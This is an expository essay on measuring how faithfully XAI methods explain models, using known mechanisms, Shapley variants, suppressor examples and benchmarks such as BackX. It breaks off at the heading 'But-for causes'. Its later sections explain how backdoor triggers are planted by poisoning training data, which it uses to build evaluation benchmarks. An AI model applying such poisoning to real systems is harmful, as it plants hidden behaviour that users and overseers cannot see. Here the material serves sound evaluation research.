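# Causal metrics of explanation fidelity: benchmarking XAI methods against known mechanisms

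## What explanation fidelity is and how a causal benchmark measures it

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that develops methods for explaining why an AI system produced a given output. This was fairly easy with early systems. MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, used hand-coded rules and could list the ones that had contributed to a diagnosis. A modern neural network instead has millions of numerical parameters adjusted by training, and nobody, including its builders, can simply read off from them why it refused one loan and granted another. An XAI method's explanation is a claim about the model, so it can be wrong. *Explanation fidelity*, often called "faithfulness", is how accurately the explanation describes what actually produces the model's output.

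Such accounts take several forms. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its importance. For a refused loan, it might give +0.5 to existing debt, −0.2 to income and 0 to postcode. A concept effect is the change in a model's output when a human-level property changes, even if that property isn't a field in the data. An example is how far a hiring model's score would move if the same cover letter came from someone with a degree. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a given behaviour, such as a handful of units in a language model said to supply the word "Tokyo" after "the capital of Japan is". An explanation can also be written in words, by the model itself or a second model, as in "I declined this application because the debts are high for this income".

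### Fidelity and plausibility

An explanation can convince people without accurately reflecting the model's reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the first quality plausibility and the second faithfulness, and argue that researchers should define and test them separately. One of their examples is a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns to write similar ones, but nothing in its training guarantees that they reflect the model it is supposed to explain. They also describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

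An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that come with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misstate what the model used. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that people may find an explanation more understandable when it matches what they already believed, so selecting for understandability can introduce bias.

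Part of the literature uses "fidelity" more narrowly, to mean how well a simplified stand-in model reproduces the original model's outputs. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, object that different explanations can score alike on this measure and still give inconsistent accounts of the model. The objection seems right, because two programs can compute the same answers in different ways. Below, "fidelity" always has the wider meaning.

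### When methods disagree

XAI methods often explain the same prediction differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how much these explanations can differ. They trained a neural network on data about 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features for each, to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial tool that judges use to gauge the likelihood of reoffending, had rated a defendant high or low risk. They then applied six attribution methods to the same predictions. LIME fits a linear model around the case being explained. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features. The other four use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as a feature changes.

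For 10 of the 15 pairs formed by the six methods, the rank correlation between the two orderings of the features was negative on multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this. With only seven features, Krishna and colleagues could run KernelSHAP over all 128 combinations and get exact Shapley values, and for the other sampling methods they increased the number of samples until the results changed little. The methods disagreed more on a text classifier. On images, the disagreement depended on the unit of analysis. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 over large image segments, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods, had one of 0.001 over single pixels.

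Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had encountered conflicting explanations in their work. One recalled a loan denial for which bankruptcy pushed towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate study, the researchers showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Most based their choice on a method's reputation or publication date, a better match with intuition, or the habit of using LIME and SHAP on tabular data. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to decide, is weaker than it sounds because it rests on 14 respondents. Only two of them mentioned checking fidelity with a metric.

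Part of the disagreement is not error at all. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the point that many methods compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. A model simple enough to check by hand shows how. Let the output be

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁ + x₂

with x₃ present in the data but unused, and take the input (0.25, 1, 1). The plain gradient is (2, 1, 0) and puts x₁ first. Gradient×Input, which multiplies each slope by the value of the feature, gives (0.5, 1, 0) and puts x₂ first. Neither contains a mistake. The gradient answers how fast the output moves when somebody nudges an input, and Gradient×Input answers how much each input adds compared with an input of zero.

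Explanation methods can diverge in more ways when the model is less simple. *GRANITE* (2026) lists two differences, in how methods treat interactions between features and in whether they credit a feature for another feature that it correlates with. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that even a single method can give conflicting explanations when its settings change. One response is to trust an explanation more when several methods converge on it. *XALIGN* (2026) treats such agreement as a practical sign of robustness. Its case studies include credit decisions, where TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME sometimes differed even on the direction of a feature's influence. Agreement is limited evidence of fidelity, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both target Shapley values, so some of their agreement comes from that shared definition and would occur whatever the model did.

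Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people also cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. They reject answer keys written by people because these reflect what the model should do, whereas an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes the same distinction in its online catalogue of metrics, where it lists comparisons with human annotations under plausibility.

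*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2026) illustrates the risk of judging an explanation by its appearance with a classifier that labels a photograph as a bird and a heat map of the regions behind the decision. If the map highlights the bird, the model may be sound and the map faithful, or the model may rely on something irrelevant that the map misreports. If the map highlights the background, either it has exposed a real fault in the model or the map itself is wrong. A viewer who judges by appearance draws the right conclusion in only one of these four cases. In the COMPAS study, for example, one participant remarked that Gradient×Input treated only sensitive features, such as age and race, as influential. Someone who expects a decent model would be inclined to discard that explanation, even though it should be kept if the network does rely on race.

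Researchers have proposed many automatic scores to replace human judgement. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 relevant publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. Some of these metrics delete or insert features and measure how the output changes. Most have no independent answer to check against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and it calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

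### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that XAI has always had a ground truth, which is the causal model that governs the system. By this he means a *structural causal model* (SCM), which consists of background variables U that come from outside the model, variables V that the model accounts for, an equation for each variable in V stating how its causes and background noise determine it, and a probability distribution over U.

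Take a lender's scoring model. E is an applicant's years of education after school, I is income in thousands, and S is the score. Suppose that

I = 3E + U

S = I + 2E

where U stands for everything else that moves income. One applicant has E = 2 and I = 10, and therefore S = 14.

An *intervention*, written do(I = 16), replaces the equation for income with the value 16. It leaves education at 2 and recomputes everything downstream of income, so the score becomes 16 + 4 = 20. Comparing the applicant with someone else who earns 16 would mix the effects of income and education, because high earners here tend to have more education, which itself raises the score.

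A *counterfactual* describes what this particular applicant's score would have been with four years of education instead of two, all else about the person being equal. Calculating it takes three steps.

1. Abduction works back from the observed facts to the background noise. Since 10 = 3 × 2 + U, this applicant's U is 4.
2. Action makes the change, replacing whatever determined education with E = 4.
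3. Prediction runs the equations forward with the same U. Income becomes 12 + 4 = 16 and the score becomes 16 + 8 = 24.

The abduction step makes the answer a single number, 10 points more than the applicant got. Without that step, the answer would be 20 + U, a range of scores across the population of applicants. Of the 10 points, 6 come through higher income and 4 come directly from education. "The effect of education" is therefore 10 if income is allowed to respond and 4 if it is held fixed. The person asking has to specify which effect they mean, because the equations don't determine it.

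The abduction step is usually trivial inside a neural network. Karimi treats the layers and outputs as the variables of the SCM, and the particular input and any randomness in the computation as the background U, so anyone who has the input already has most of U. In XAI, a "counterfactual explanation" commonly means a similar input that gets a different prediction. Bjøru and colleagues prefer to call this a contrastive explanation, because it need not involve abduction and "counterfactual" has a different meaning in the study of causality.

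Karimi sorts XAI into six types of question and offers a proof that the true SCM is both sufficient and necessary for answering them. Sufficiency is straightforward, because a complete SCM determines every interventional and counterfactual quantity. I would put less weight on the proof of necessity if it stood alone, because it assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, which is very nearly the conclusion.

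Karimi acknowledges that such complete causal knowledge is rarely accessible in real applications. A causal benchmark avoids this problem by using a system for which that knowledge is available.

### The five parts of a causal benchmark

A causal benchmark needs a system with a known mechanism, a reference quantity, a set of interventions, a translation of the explanation into comparable form, and a comparison function. The model f = 2x₁ + x₂ is enough to illustrate all five, and the benchmark by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues is a full-scale example.

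In the small case, the mechanism is the formula itself. The DFKI catalogue lists somewhat richer systems of the same type, including decision trees and small networks with hand-set parameters. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues start from FunnyBirds, a collection of synthetic bird pictures in which a combination of parts such as beak, wings and tail determines the class. They reduce the pictures to silhouettes, convert the outlines into time series, and add a table of three numerical features with a formula for the label. Then they train an ordinary model on each kind of data. They treat whatever the trained model responds to as the ground truth, even if it learned the wrong rule, so they do not consider it a problem that a time-series classifier has an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of only 0.63.

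The reference quantity is the causal number that serves as the correct answer. For f it can be the change in output when one input rises from 0 to 1 and the others stay put, which gives (2, 1, 0). Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

that is, the drop in the model's output when part j goes.

The interventions define what "without" means. On a silhouette, removing the wings means painting those pixels in the background colour. The original FunnyBirds training set includes birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is not an unusual input for the model. In the table, the intervention lowers a feature by one step out of a hundred. The formula for gⱼ is the same in both settings, but it measures the effect of removing a whole part on pictures and something close to a local slope on tables.

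An explanation that is already a list of three numbers is easy to translate. Dividing the effects (2, 1, 0) by their sum gives (0.67, 0.33, 0), and an explanation of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) already sums to 1. This division discards absolute size, so an explanation of (200, 100, 0) would count as perfect. For the bird images, attribution methods score pixels or patches while the interventions act on body parts, so every pixel in a part receives that part's value. With a sentence such as "mostly the first input", somebody would have to decide which numbers it stands for.

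The comparison function turns the two lists into a score. For the explanation (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), summed absolute error gives 0.17 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.40. Half of that comes from the weight on x₃, which the model never uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use other functions, including a similarity that adds up the smaller of the two numbers for each feature, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up gⱼ log(gⱼ/eⱼ), where eⱼ is the explanation's number for feature j. The choice of function matters when comparing this explanation with another, such as (0.9, 0.1, 0), which overrates x₁ but leaves out x₃.

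| Comparison function | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed absolute error (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.47 | the first |
| Similarity (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.77 | the first |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.20 | the second |
| Order of the features | correct | correct | a tie |

The divergence multiplies each feature's term by that feature's true importance, which is zero for x₃. The false weight on x₃ therefore adds nothing directly and raises the first explanation's divergence only by leaving less weight for x₁ and x₂.

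Changing the interventions has a similar result. If each input rises from 0 only to its value in the earlier example, (0.25, 1, 1), the effects are (0.5, 1, 0), or (0.33, 0.67, 0) after scaling. The error of the first explanation increases from 0.40 to 0.73, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed.

### Three senses of "objective"

Advocates of automatic metrics often call them objective, which can mean at least three things. One is that anyone who repeats the measurement gets the same result. The arithmetic above easily meets this standard, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues have published their code and trained models, which are most of what someone would need to repeat their measurements. Methods that draw random samples may still give slightly different results from run to run.

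It can also mean independent of human taste. Dembinsky and colleagues use the word in roughly this way, for metrics that need no experiments with people. A causal benchmark fits this meaning, at least for attributions, because nobody rates how sensible an explanation looks.

The most demanding sense is independence from the designer's choices. The small example fails to meet it because the better explanation changed with the comparison function, and the most important feature changed with the range of the intervention. The settings of the methods under test can also affect the results. On silhouettes, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues gave LIME 1,500 samples and KernelSHAP 25, so a poor result for KernelSHAP might be partly due to its small sample. Some results, however, are the same whoever designs the test. No intervention on x₃ alone changes the output of f, so an explanation that names x₃ as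 a cause of that output is mistaken.

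## Fixing the true mechanism: the data, the model and planted features

A benchmark that scores explanations against a known mechanism must specify whether that mechanism is the process that generated the data or the computation the trained model performs. The first determines how features and labels are related, and the second turns the features the model receives into predictions. Training pushes the model's computation towards accurate predictions but doesn't make it a copy of the data-generating process, so an explanation can be right about the model and wrong about the process, or the reverse.

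The gap is obvious when a model has learned a bad rule, such as recognising ships by the water around them. It can also exist in a model that never makes a mistake, as an example with only two features can show.

### Suppressor variables

Suppose somebody weighs flour in a bowl. Let x₁ be the reading on the scale, x₂ the weight of the empty bowl and y the weight of the flour, each expressed as a difference from its average. Then

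x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

y = z

where z is the flour and d is the bowl. Assume that z and d are independent and follow the same normal distribution around zero, so their variances are equal. The best model is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂

and it is always right, because (z + d) − d = z.

The weight of the bowl, x₂, has zero correlation with the amount of flour, y, but the model must use it to predict y exactly. With only the scale reading, x₁, the best prediction is x₁/2, because a high reading is as likely to come from a heavy bowl as from a lot of flour. The error of this prediction has half the variance of y. Adding x₂ removes the error completely.

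Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a *suppressor variable*. It has no statistical relation to the target by itself, but a model can use it to subtract noise from a feature that is related to the target. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, give an example from photographs. Background pixels that contain no information about the object may still carry information about the lighting, and a model can use them to normalise the brightness of the whole image.

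Changing the bowl's weight affects the prediction if the change is made at the model's input, but not if it is made in the kitchen. Moving the flour to a heavier bowl changes d, which raises x₁ and x₂ by the same amount and leaves the prediction unchanged. Entering a heavier bowl weight into the model without changing the scale reading raises only x₂, so the prediction falls substantially. Neither change alters the amount of flour, and tampering with the scale wouldn't either, because the reading is an effect of the flour, not a cause of it.

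### Two sets of Shapley values for one prediction

Shapley values can describe either side of this example. With two features the formulas are

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(2)]

φ₂ = ½[v(2) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(1)]

where v is the expected output of the model when only the listed features have their actual values. The formulas leave open what happens to the unlisted ones. Interventional Shapley values draw them from their overall distribution, ignoring any link with the features that stay fixed. Conditional Shapley values draw them only from cases that match the fixed features, so the links in the data remain.

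For the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, the model's output is 1. Both versions give the average output, 0, when no features are fixed, and 1 when both features are fixed. They differ only when one feature is fixed.

If only x₁ is fixed at 2, the interventional version uses the average bowl weight, 0, and gives 2 − 0 = 2. The conditional version gives the average output among cases with a reading of 2. Flour and bowl contribute equally to such readings on average, so the expected flour and the expected output are both 1. If only x₂ is fixed at 1, the interventional version uses the average reading, 0, and gives 0 − 1 = −1. The conditional version gives 0, because cases with a bowl of that weight contain an average amount of flour.

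| | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By intervention | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| By conditioning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Putting the first row into the formulas gives

φ₁ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(1 − (−1)) = 2

φ₂ = ½(−1 − 0) + ½(1 − 2) = −1

and the second row gives

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

The interventional answer, (2, −1), describes the model's computation. It reproduces the two terms of x₁ − x₂ and would stay the same if flour and bowls were related differently but had the same averages. The conditional answer, (1, 0), depends on how the features occur together in the data. It looks like the answer someone interested in flour would want, because it attributes nothing to the bowl.

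However, that zero is partly a coincidence. For a general input, the conditional values are φ₁ = ¾x₁ − ½x₂ and φ₂ = ¼x₁ − ½x₂. The second equals (z − d)/4, so it is zero only when flour and bowl deviate from their averages by the same amount, as they do at (2, 1).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | Interventional values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
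| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, −1) | (0.25, −0.25) |

At (2, 0) the roles are reversed, and only the conditional version credits the bowl. This is reasonable because someone who knows only that the reading is 2 expects 1 unit of flour, and learning that the bowl is average raises the estimate to 2. The bowl is informative once the reading is known, and conditional Shapley values include that information. A measure that gives x₂ zero at every input has to exclude it and use only each feature's separate association with y, such as its covariance with y.

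Conditioning can also give credit to a feature that the model never uses. If we replace f with a model that returns x₁, its interventional values at (2, 1) are (2, 0), but its conditional values are (1.5, 0.5), because a heavy bowl makes a high reading more likely. The 0.5 is wrong as a description of that model, because x₂ has no effect on its output.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers often describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and being "true to the data". Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness requires explanations to be true to the model. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, apply the same commitment to benchmark design by requiring that a benchmark not change the explained model's input-output mapping. If the mapping changes during the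 test, nobody can tell whether a mismatch between explanation and prediction comes from a bad explanation or from the change.

Clark and colleagues argue that the data should define the true mechanism. A person who sees high importance on a suppressor may wrongly conclude that it is related to the target. More broadly, they argue that nobody can understand a model with several inputs without knowing the distribution it was trained on. They therefore distrust the "faithfulness" metrics in other toolkits, which, according to their earlier studies, reward explanations that put arbitrarily large importance on suppressors.

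The worry about readers is fair, because a doctor looking for a biological marker of a disease would be misled by an explanation that ranks a correction term beside the marker itself. But someone who wants to know how a lender's score would respond to a corrected entry on the form needs the interventional number. If fidelity means describing what actually produces the output, an explanation has to be judged against the model. The function f does subtract x₂, and the fact that x₂ measures noise in x₁ adds to that statement without making it wrong.

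Being true to the model has its own drawback. The interventional calculation pairs one case's reading with another case's bowl, and some of those pairs would imply a negative amount of flour. A linear model handles such inputs without trouble, but a neural network may behave arbitrarily on inputs unlike its training data. The resulting numbers then accurately describe behaviour that never occurs in use. Yang and colleagues separately require that the benchmark not change the distribution of the inputs.

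### Image benchmarks that count suppressors as errors

XAI-TRIS, a benchmark that Clark and colleagues built into their EXACT platform, puts the data-side answer into practice. Its images contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, against a noisy background. In the simplest version, a T shape near the top left marks one class and an L shape near the bottom right marks the other. The generating equation, leaving out an optional rotation and shift, is

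x = α(H ∘ a) + (1 − α)(G ∘ η)

where a is the shape, η is random noise, H and G are smoothing filters, and α sets how strongly the shape stands out. A second version multiplies shape and background together. A third moves and rotates the shapes at random. The fourth puts both shapes in every image and defines the class by whether they have the same sign or opposite signs, so neither shape is informative alone. Each version comes with white noise, smoothed noise or photographs from ImageNet as the background, which makes 12 classification problems.

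The smoothing filter G creates the suppressors by making neighbouring background pixels resemble each other, so a pixel just outside the T carries information about the noise inside it. The outer pixel corresponds to the bowl and the inner one to the scale. With white noise, the background pixels are independent, so the outer pixel carries no information about the noise inside the T.

The benchmark defines the correct explanation as the set of pixels that the shape occupies. Where the positions are fixed, the set includes both positions, because the absence of an L is as informative as the presence of a T. Any importance outside the set counts as a false positive. Clark and colleagues use three metrics. Precision is the fraction of the k most important pixels that belong to the set, where k is the size of the set. Importance mass accuracy is the share of all importance that falls inside the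 set. The earth mover's distance measures how far the importance would have to move across the image to cover the set evenly. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the largest possible distance.

These metrics can disagree, particularly about suppressors. The images are 64 pixels on a side, so the longest distance, from corner to corner, is about 89 pixels. If an explanation puts all its importance on background pixels near the shape, so that each unit has to move 5 pixels, it scores 1 − 5/89 ≈ 0.94 on the earth mover's metric and 0 on importance mass accuracy. The most useful suppressors in this benchmark are close to the shape, where the smoothing is strongest, so a distance-based metric penalizes only lightly the error that the benchmark is meant to catch.

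The earlier studies behind the platform tested up to 16 attribution methods from two standard software packages. For XAI-TRIS the models were a logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network) and a convolutional network, the usual type for images. Clark and colleagues say that popular methods often struggle to beat random baselines. The random baseline for precision is low, because the two shapes cover only 2 × 4 × 64 = 512 of the 4,096 pixels before smoothing widens them, so an explanation made of random numbers would score about 0.125. Some methods also did worse than edge detectors, simple filters that outline the shapes in an image.

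The comparison with edge detectors casts doubt on the benchmark as well as the methods. An edge detector doesn't use the model, so it would return the same outline for a classifier that relies on the T, one that relies on the background, and one with random weights. If it can outscore the explanation methods, the benchmark rewards finding the shape, and a high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation describes the model.

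Clark and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that the model should ideally learn only the patterns that define the classes, but concede that in practice models use suppressors too. Their evidence is the explanations themselves, which is somewhat circular because the explanations are what is being tested. In a linear model, however, anyone can check the weights, and the best model for the bowl example has a weight of −1 on the suppressor. Taking absolute values, the exact account of that model, (2, −1), has an importance mass accuracy of 2/3 because a third of its importance is on x₂. An explanation of (2, 0) gets a perfect 1, although it leaves out one of the formula's two terms.

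Results on another of the platform's datasets suggest that such scores depend heavily on the model. The dataset consists of brain scans from 1,007 healthy adults, with three to five artificial lesions painted on each image slice, and the task is to tell regular lesions from irregular ones. The suppressors are pixels of brain tissue outside the lesions, which help a model subtract the tissue underneath them. The study that introduced the dataset found that explanations improved with deeper pre-training and with pre-training on the same kind of scan, so a change in the model's training can raise a method's score without any change in the method. Clark and colleagues also report that explanations differ between architectures that perform equally well.

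Low scores on white-noise backgrounds would be better evidence against a method, because the best model gains nothing by using the background there. An imperfectly trained network might still use it, so the designer has to control the model as well as the data to rule that out.

### Networks with weights set by hand

The most direct way to control the mechanism is to write the network's weights instead of training them. The benchmark then needs no assumption about what the network learned. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* describes a convolutional image classifier built this way and derives the correct attributions from its construction. In *BEAM*, a conference paper presented in August 2026, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) extend the approach to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They contrast their derived ground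 truths with the "guessed" ones of earlier work.

Both papers measure more than an explanation's overall distance from the right answer. The earlier one scores precision (whether the highlighted inputs contribute) separately from recall (whether the explanation has found all the contributions), and it also scores positive and negative contributions separately. On the bowl model, where the true contributions are (2, −1), an explanation of (2, 0) would have perfect precision but would miss the negative contribution entirely. EXACT's importance mass accuracy gives the same explanation a perfect score.

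BEAM's abstract reports four weaknesses in widely used attribution methods. They describe positively and negatively contributing pixels with unequal fidelity. They highlight every instance of a concept even when only some instances affect the output. They explain non-linear relationships incorrectly, and they fail to show when the absence of a feature is what places an input in a class.

The last of these can be reproduced on paper with a network whose output is 1 − x₁. When x₁ is 0, the output is 1 because the feature is missing, but Gradient×Input gives −1 × 0 = 0, which assigns the feature no importance. A network can show the second weakness if it detects a certain shape anywhere in an image and then gives zero weight to detections in the right half. An explanation that highlights every shape has found what the first stage detects but missed what the second stage discards. The detections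 on the right can't affect the output because their weight is zero, whereas in a trained network a critic could argue that they might.

The designer of a hand-built network can trace every path from input to output, and so can rule out an unknown route to the same output. The construction may still contain a mistake, such as a filter meant for one shape that also responds to a texture, but running the network on test images can expose it. No benchmark with a trained model provides this degree of certainty.

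The weights still don't determine which numbers count as the right attribution. For example, a single unit that outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 if either input is then set to 0. Each input could get an attribution of 1, because each is necessary, or ½, because together they produced an output of 1. Both answers follow from the same fully known network. Deriving the right attribution from the weights therefore requires choosing a rule, and a method that targets a different rule will lose points even if it makes no error about the network.

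A hand-built network is also tidier than most trained ones. Training tends to spread a computation over many units with overlapping roles, and attribution methods may fail there in ways that a hand-built network would not reveal. Some other benchmarks use trained networks, for instance ones trained on Boolean formulae. Others compile programs into transformers, so the mechanism is still known with certainty but the architecture is that of a language model. For images, planted triggers are the main compromise between certainty about the mechanism and realistic training.

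### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker inserts into a model by tampering with its training data. The attacker stamps a pattern, called the trigger, on some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained model then classifies ordinary images normally but assigns any image with the trigger to the target class. Benchmark designers can use the same method to produce predictions whose cause they know.

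*What Do You See?* (2020) used this idea to test seven explanation methods on 36 models, with triggers that varied in colour, shape, texture, location and size. Only one method could uncover the whole trigger region. That method was "model-free", meaning it doesn't depend on a model's internal structure.

Whether the six methods were wrong depends on what the models had learned. Suppose the trigger is a block of four white pixels. Network A responds only if all four pixels are white, network B responds if at least two are, and network C responds if the top-left pixel is white and ignores the other three. All three networks assign every stamped image to the target class and classify unstamped images normally, so the usual checks on a backdoor can't distinguish them. An explanation that highlights only the top-left pixel is correct for network C, but a test that requires the whole block would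 fail it. The same test would pass an explanation that highlights the whole block, even though three of those pixels have no effect on network C's output.

*Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* identifies this as a weakness of earlier trigger benchmarks and calls it "trigger generalization". A network trained on one trigger often responds to other patterns as well. To address this, the paper adds an adversarial procedure to the training, with two stages in each round.

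1. An inner search looks for the worst potential trigger, meaning a pattern that activates the backdoor strongly while differing as much as possible from the intended trigger.
2. An outer step adjusts the network to weaken that pattern's effect, while keeping the correct response to clean images and to images with the real trigger.

For the four-pixel block, the search would soon find that two white pixels activate network B and that one activates network C, and training would push both networks towards A. This addresses alternative routes better than only checking that the trigger works. But it can suppress only the alternatives that the search finds, so it makes the intended mechanism more likely without proving that it is the only one.

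### BackX and its four criteria

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, BackX, around four criteria. The first two, already described, are *functional mapping invariance* (testing should not change the model) and *input distribution invariance* (testing should not change the kind of input the model receives). *Attribution verifiability* requires a correct attribution to compare with. *Metric sensitivity* requires the score to change when the attribution changes. They present these criteria as a foundation and say that they don't guarantee reliability.

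The first two criteria are hard to satisfy together. Researchers can delete pixels from an image to see whether the prediction changes, but the altered image is unlike the training data. The ROAR benchmark avoids this by retraining the model on images with pixels removed, but the explanation was about the original model. Yang and colleagues rate other benchmarks on each criterion, giving 1 for strong fulfilment, 0.5 for weak and 0 for none.

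| Type of benchmark | Total out of 4 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or inserting pixels (MoRF, LeRF, insertion and deletion games) | 2 | Altered images differ from the training data |
| Retraining on altered images (ROAR, DiffROAR) | 2 | The model changes |
| Replacing pixels in ways that reduce the shift (ROAD, DiffID) | 2.5 | Some shift in the inputs remains |
| Sensitivity checks (Sensitivity-n, SENSMAX, INFD) | 3 | No method can reach the target in practice |
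| Randomising the model's weights or labels | 2 | The model changes |
| Human annotations (Pointing Game, DiFull, DiPart) | 2.5 | Annotations give only part of the truth |
| Earlier trigger benchmarks | 2.5 | Features outside the trigger may contribute |
| Null Feature and CLEVR-XAI | 3 | Incomplete link between the answer key and the model |
| BackX | 3.5 | |

These totals come from the designers of the winning entry and weight the four criteria equally. The objections are more informative than the numbers. For example, CLEVR-XAI uses computer-generated scenes of simple objects and treats the area of the relevant object as the correct explanation. But the objects cast shadows, and a model could recognise an object partly by its shadow. An explanation that highlighted the shadow would then lose points even though it was correct.

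BackX itself has five steps.

1. Retrain a normal classifier on a dataset in which some images carry a trigger and a false label.
2. Obtain the resulting model's predictions for a clean image x and for the same image with the trigger, x̃.
3. Apply an attribution method to the prediction for x̃, producing a map of important pixels.
4. Take the top k% of pixels in that map and replace them with the corresponding pixels of the clean image.
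5. Score the method by how completely this repair undoes the trigger.

In symbols, if S is a mask with 1 for the selected pixels and 0 for the rest, the repaired image is

x̂ = x̃ ⊙ (1 − S) + x ⊙ S

where ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. One of the measures is the attack success rate, which is the share of images that the model assigns to the target class. If an explanation has located the trigger, the repair should bring this rate down.

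The design deals with the conflict between the first two criteria by doing all the retraining before any explanation is made, so the same model is explained and tested. Images with triggers were part of its training, so they aren't unusual inputs. For visible triggers, Yang and colleagues also blend the pattern into the picture like a watermark. With a visibility of α = 0.3, a trigger value of 200 over an image value of 100 becomes 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 100 = 130. A second type of backdoor uses invisible triggers that differ from image to image.

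The images x and x̃ are identical outside the trigger region, so any difference between the model's outputs must be caused by that region. Other features can still affect the level of the output, for instance if a stamped cat's ears slightly favour the target class "dog". An explanation of the full output could legitimately mention them.

The earlier ambiguity remains inside the trigger region. If an explanation ranks the top-left pixel first and the repair replaces only that pixel, networks A and C return to normal, but network B does not, because three white pixels remain and two are enough to activate its backdoor. The same explanation therefore gets different scores on networks that respond identically to the full trigger. A partly repaired image also contains a fragment of the trigger. Such fragments may never have appeared in training, even if x and x̃ both come from the training distribution,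 so the model's response to them depends on how the backdoor happened to generalise.

In BackX, Yang and colleagues take the attributions for the clean image as the ground truth for the repaired one, because a perfect repair would make the two images the same. But those attributions come from the method under test, so a method that returned an identical map for every image would match this reference perfectly. Its repairs would rarely remove the trigger, so the attack success rate would stay high. The test therefore has to rely mainly on the model's prediction rather than on the match between attributions.

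### Post-processing and the choice of output

Yang and colleagues treat two further choices as confounders because these choices change an attribution without changing the model or the method. One is post-processing, such as whether to keep the signs of the importance scores. A pixel with a score of 0.4 ranks above one with a score of −0.9 if the signs are kept, but below it if absolute values are used. The other choice is which output to explain. Suppose a model computes a cat score of x₁ + x₂ and a dog score of x₂, and both inputs are 1. Removing either input alone lowers the cat score by 1, so the contributions to that score are (1, 1). The cat score minus the dog score, which determines which class wins, falls by 1 when x₁ is removed but doesn't change when x₂ is removed, so the contributions to the difference are (1, 0).

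They found that attribution methods respond differently to these choices, and used BackX to select one consistent setup before comparing the methods. This is fairer than using each method's default settings, but it also means the setup suits finding triggers, which isn't quite the same as describing the model.

Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores can penalize a method for correctly reporting evidence that the model used against the target class. A cat image stamped with the trigger still contains evidence against "dog", the target class, and an accurate explanation may give some of those pixels large negative scores. If the benchmark discards the signs, these pixels can displace trigger pixels from the top k%. Replacing them with pixels from the clean image has no effect, because the two images are identical outside a visible trigger. If they make up half of the selection,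 only the other half can remove any of the trigger.

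## Choosing the causal quantity that counts as importance

As with the hand-built networks, knowing a mechanism completely isn't enough to determine how important each feature was, because established definitions of importance can give different numbers for the same formula and input.

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor, or has both a steady income and a clean repayment record. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the rule is

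f = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃)

where x₁ is the guarantor, x₂ the income and x₃ the record. One applicant has all three and gets the loan. How much did each of them matter?

### But-for causes

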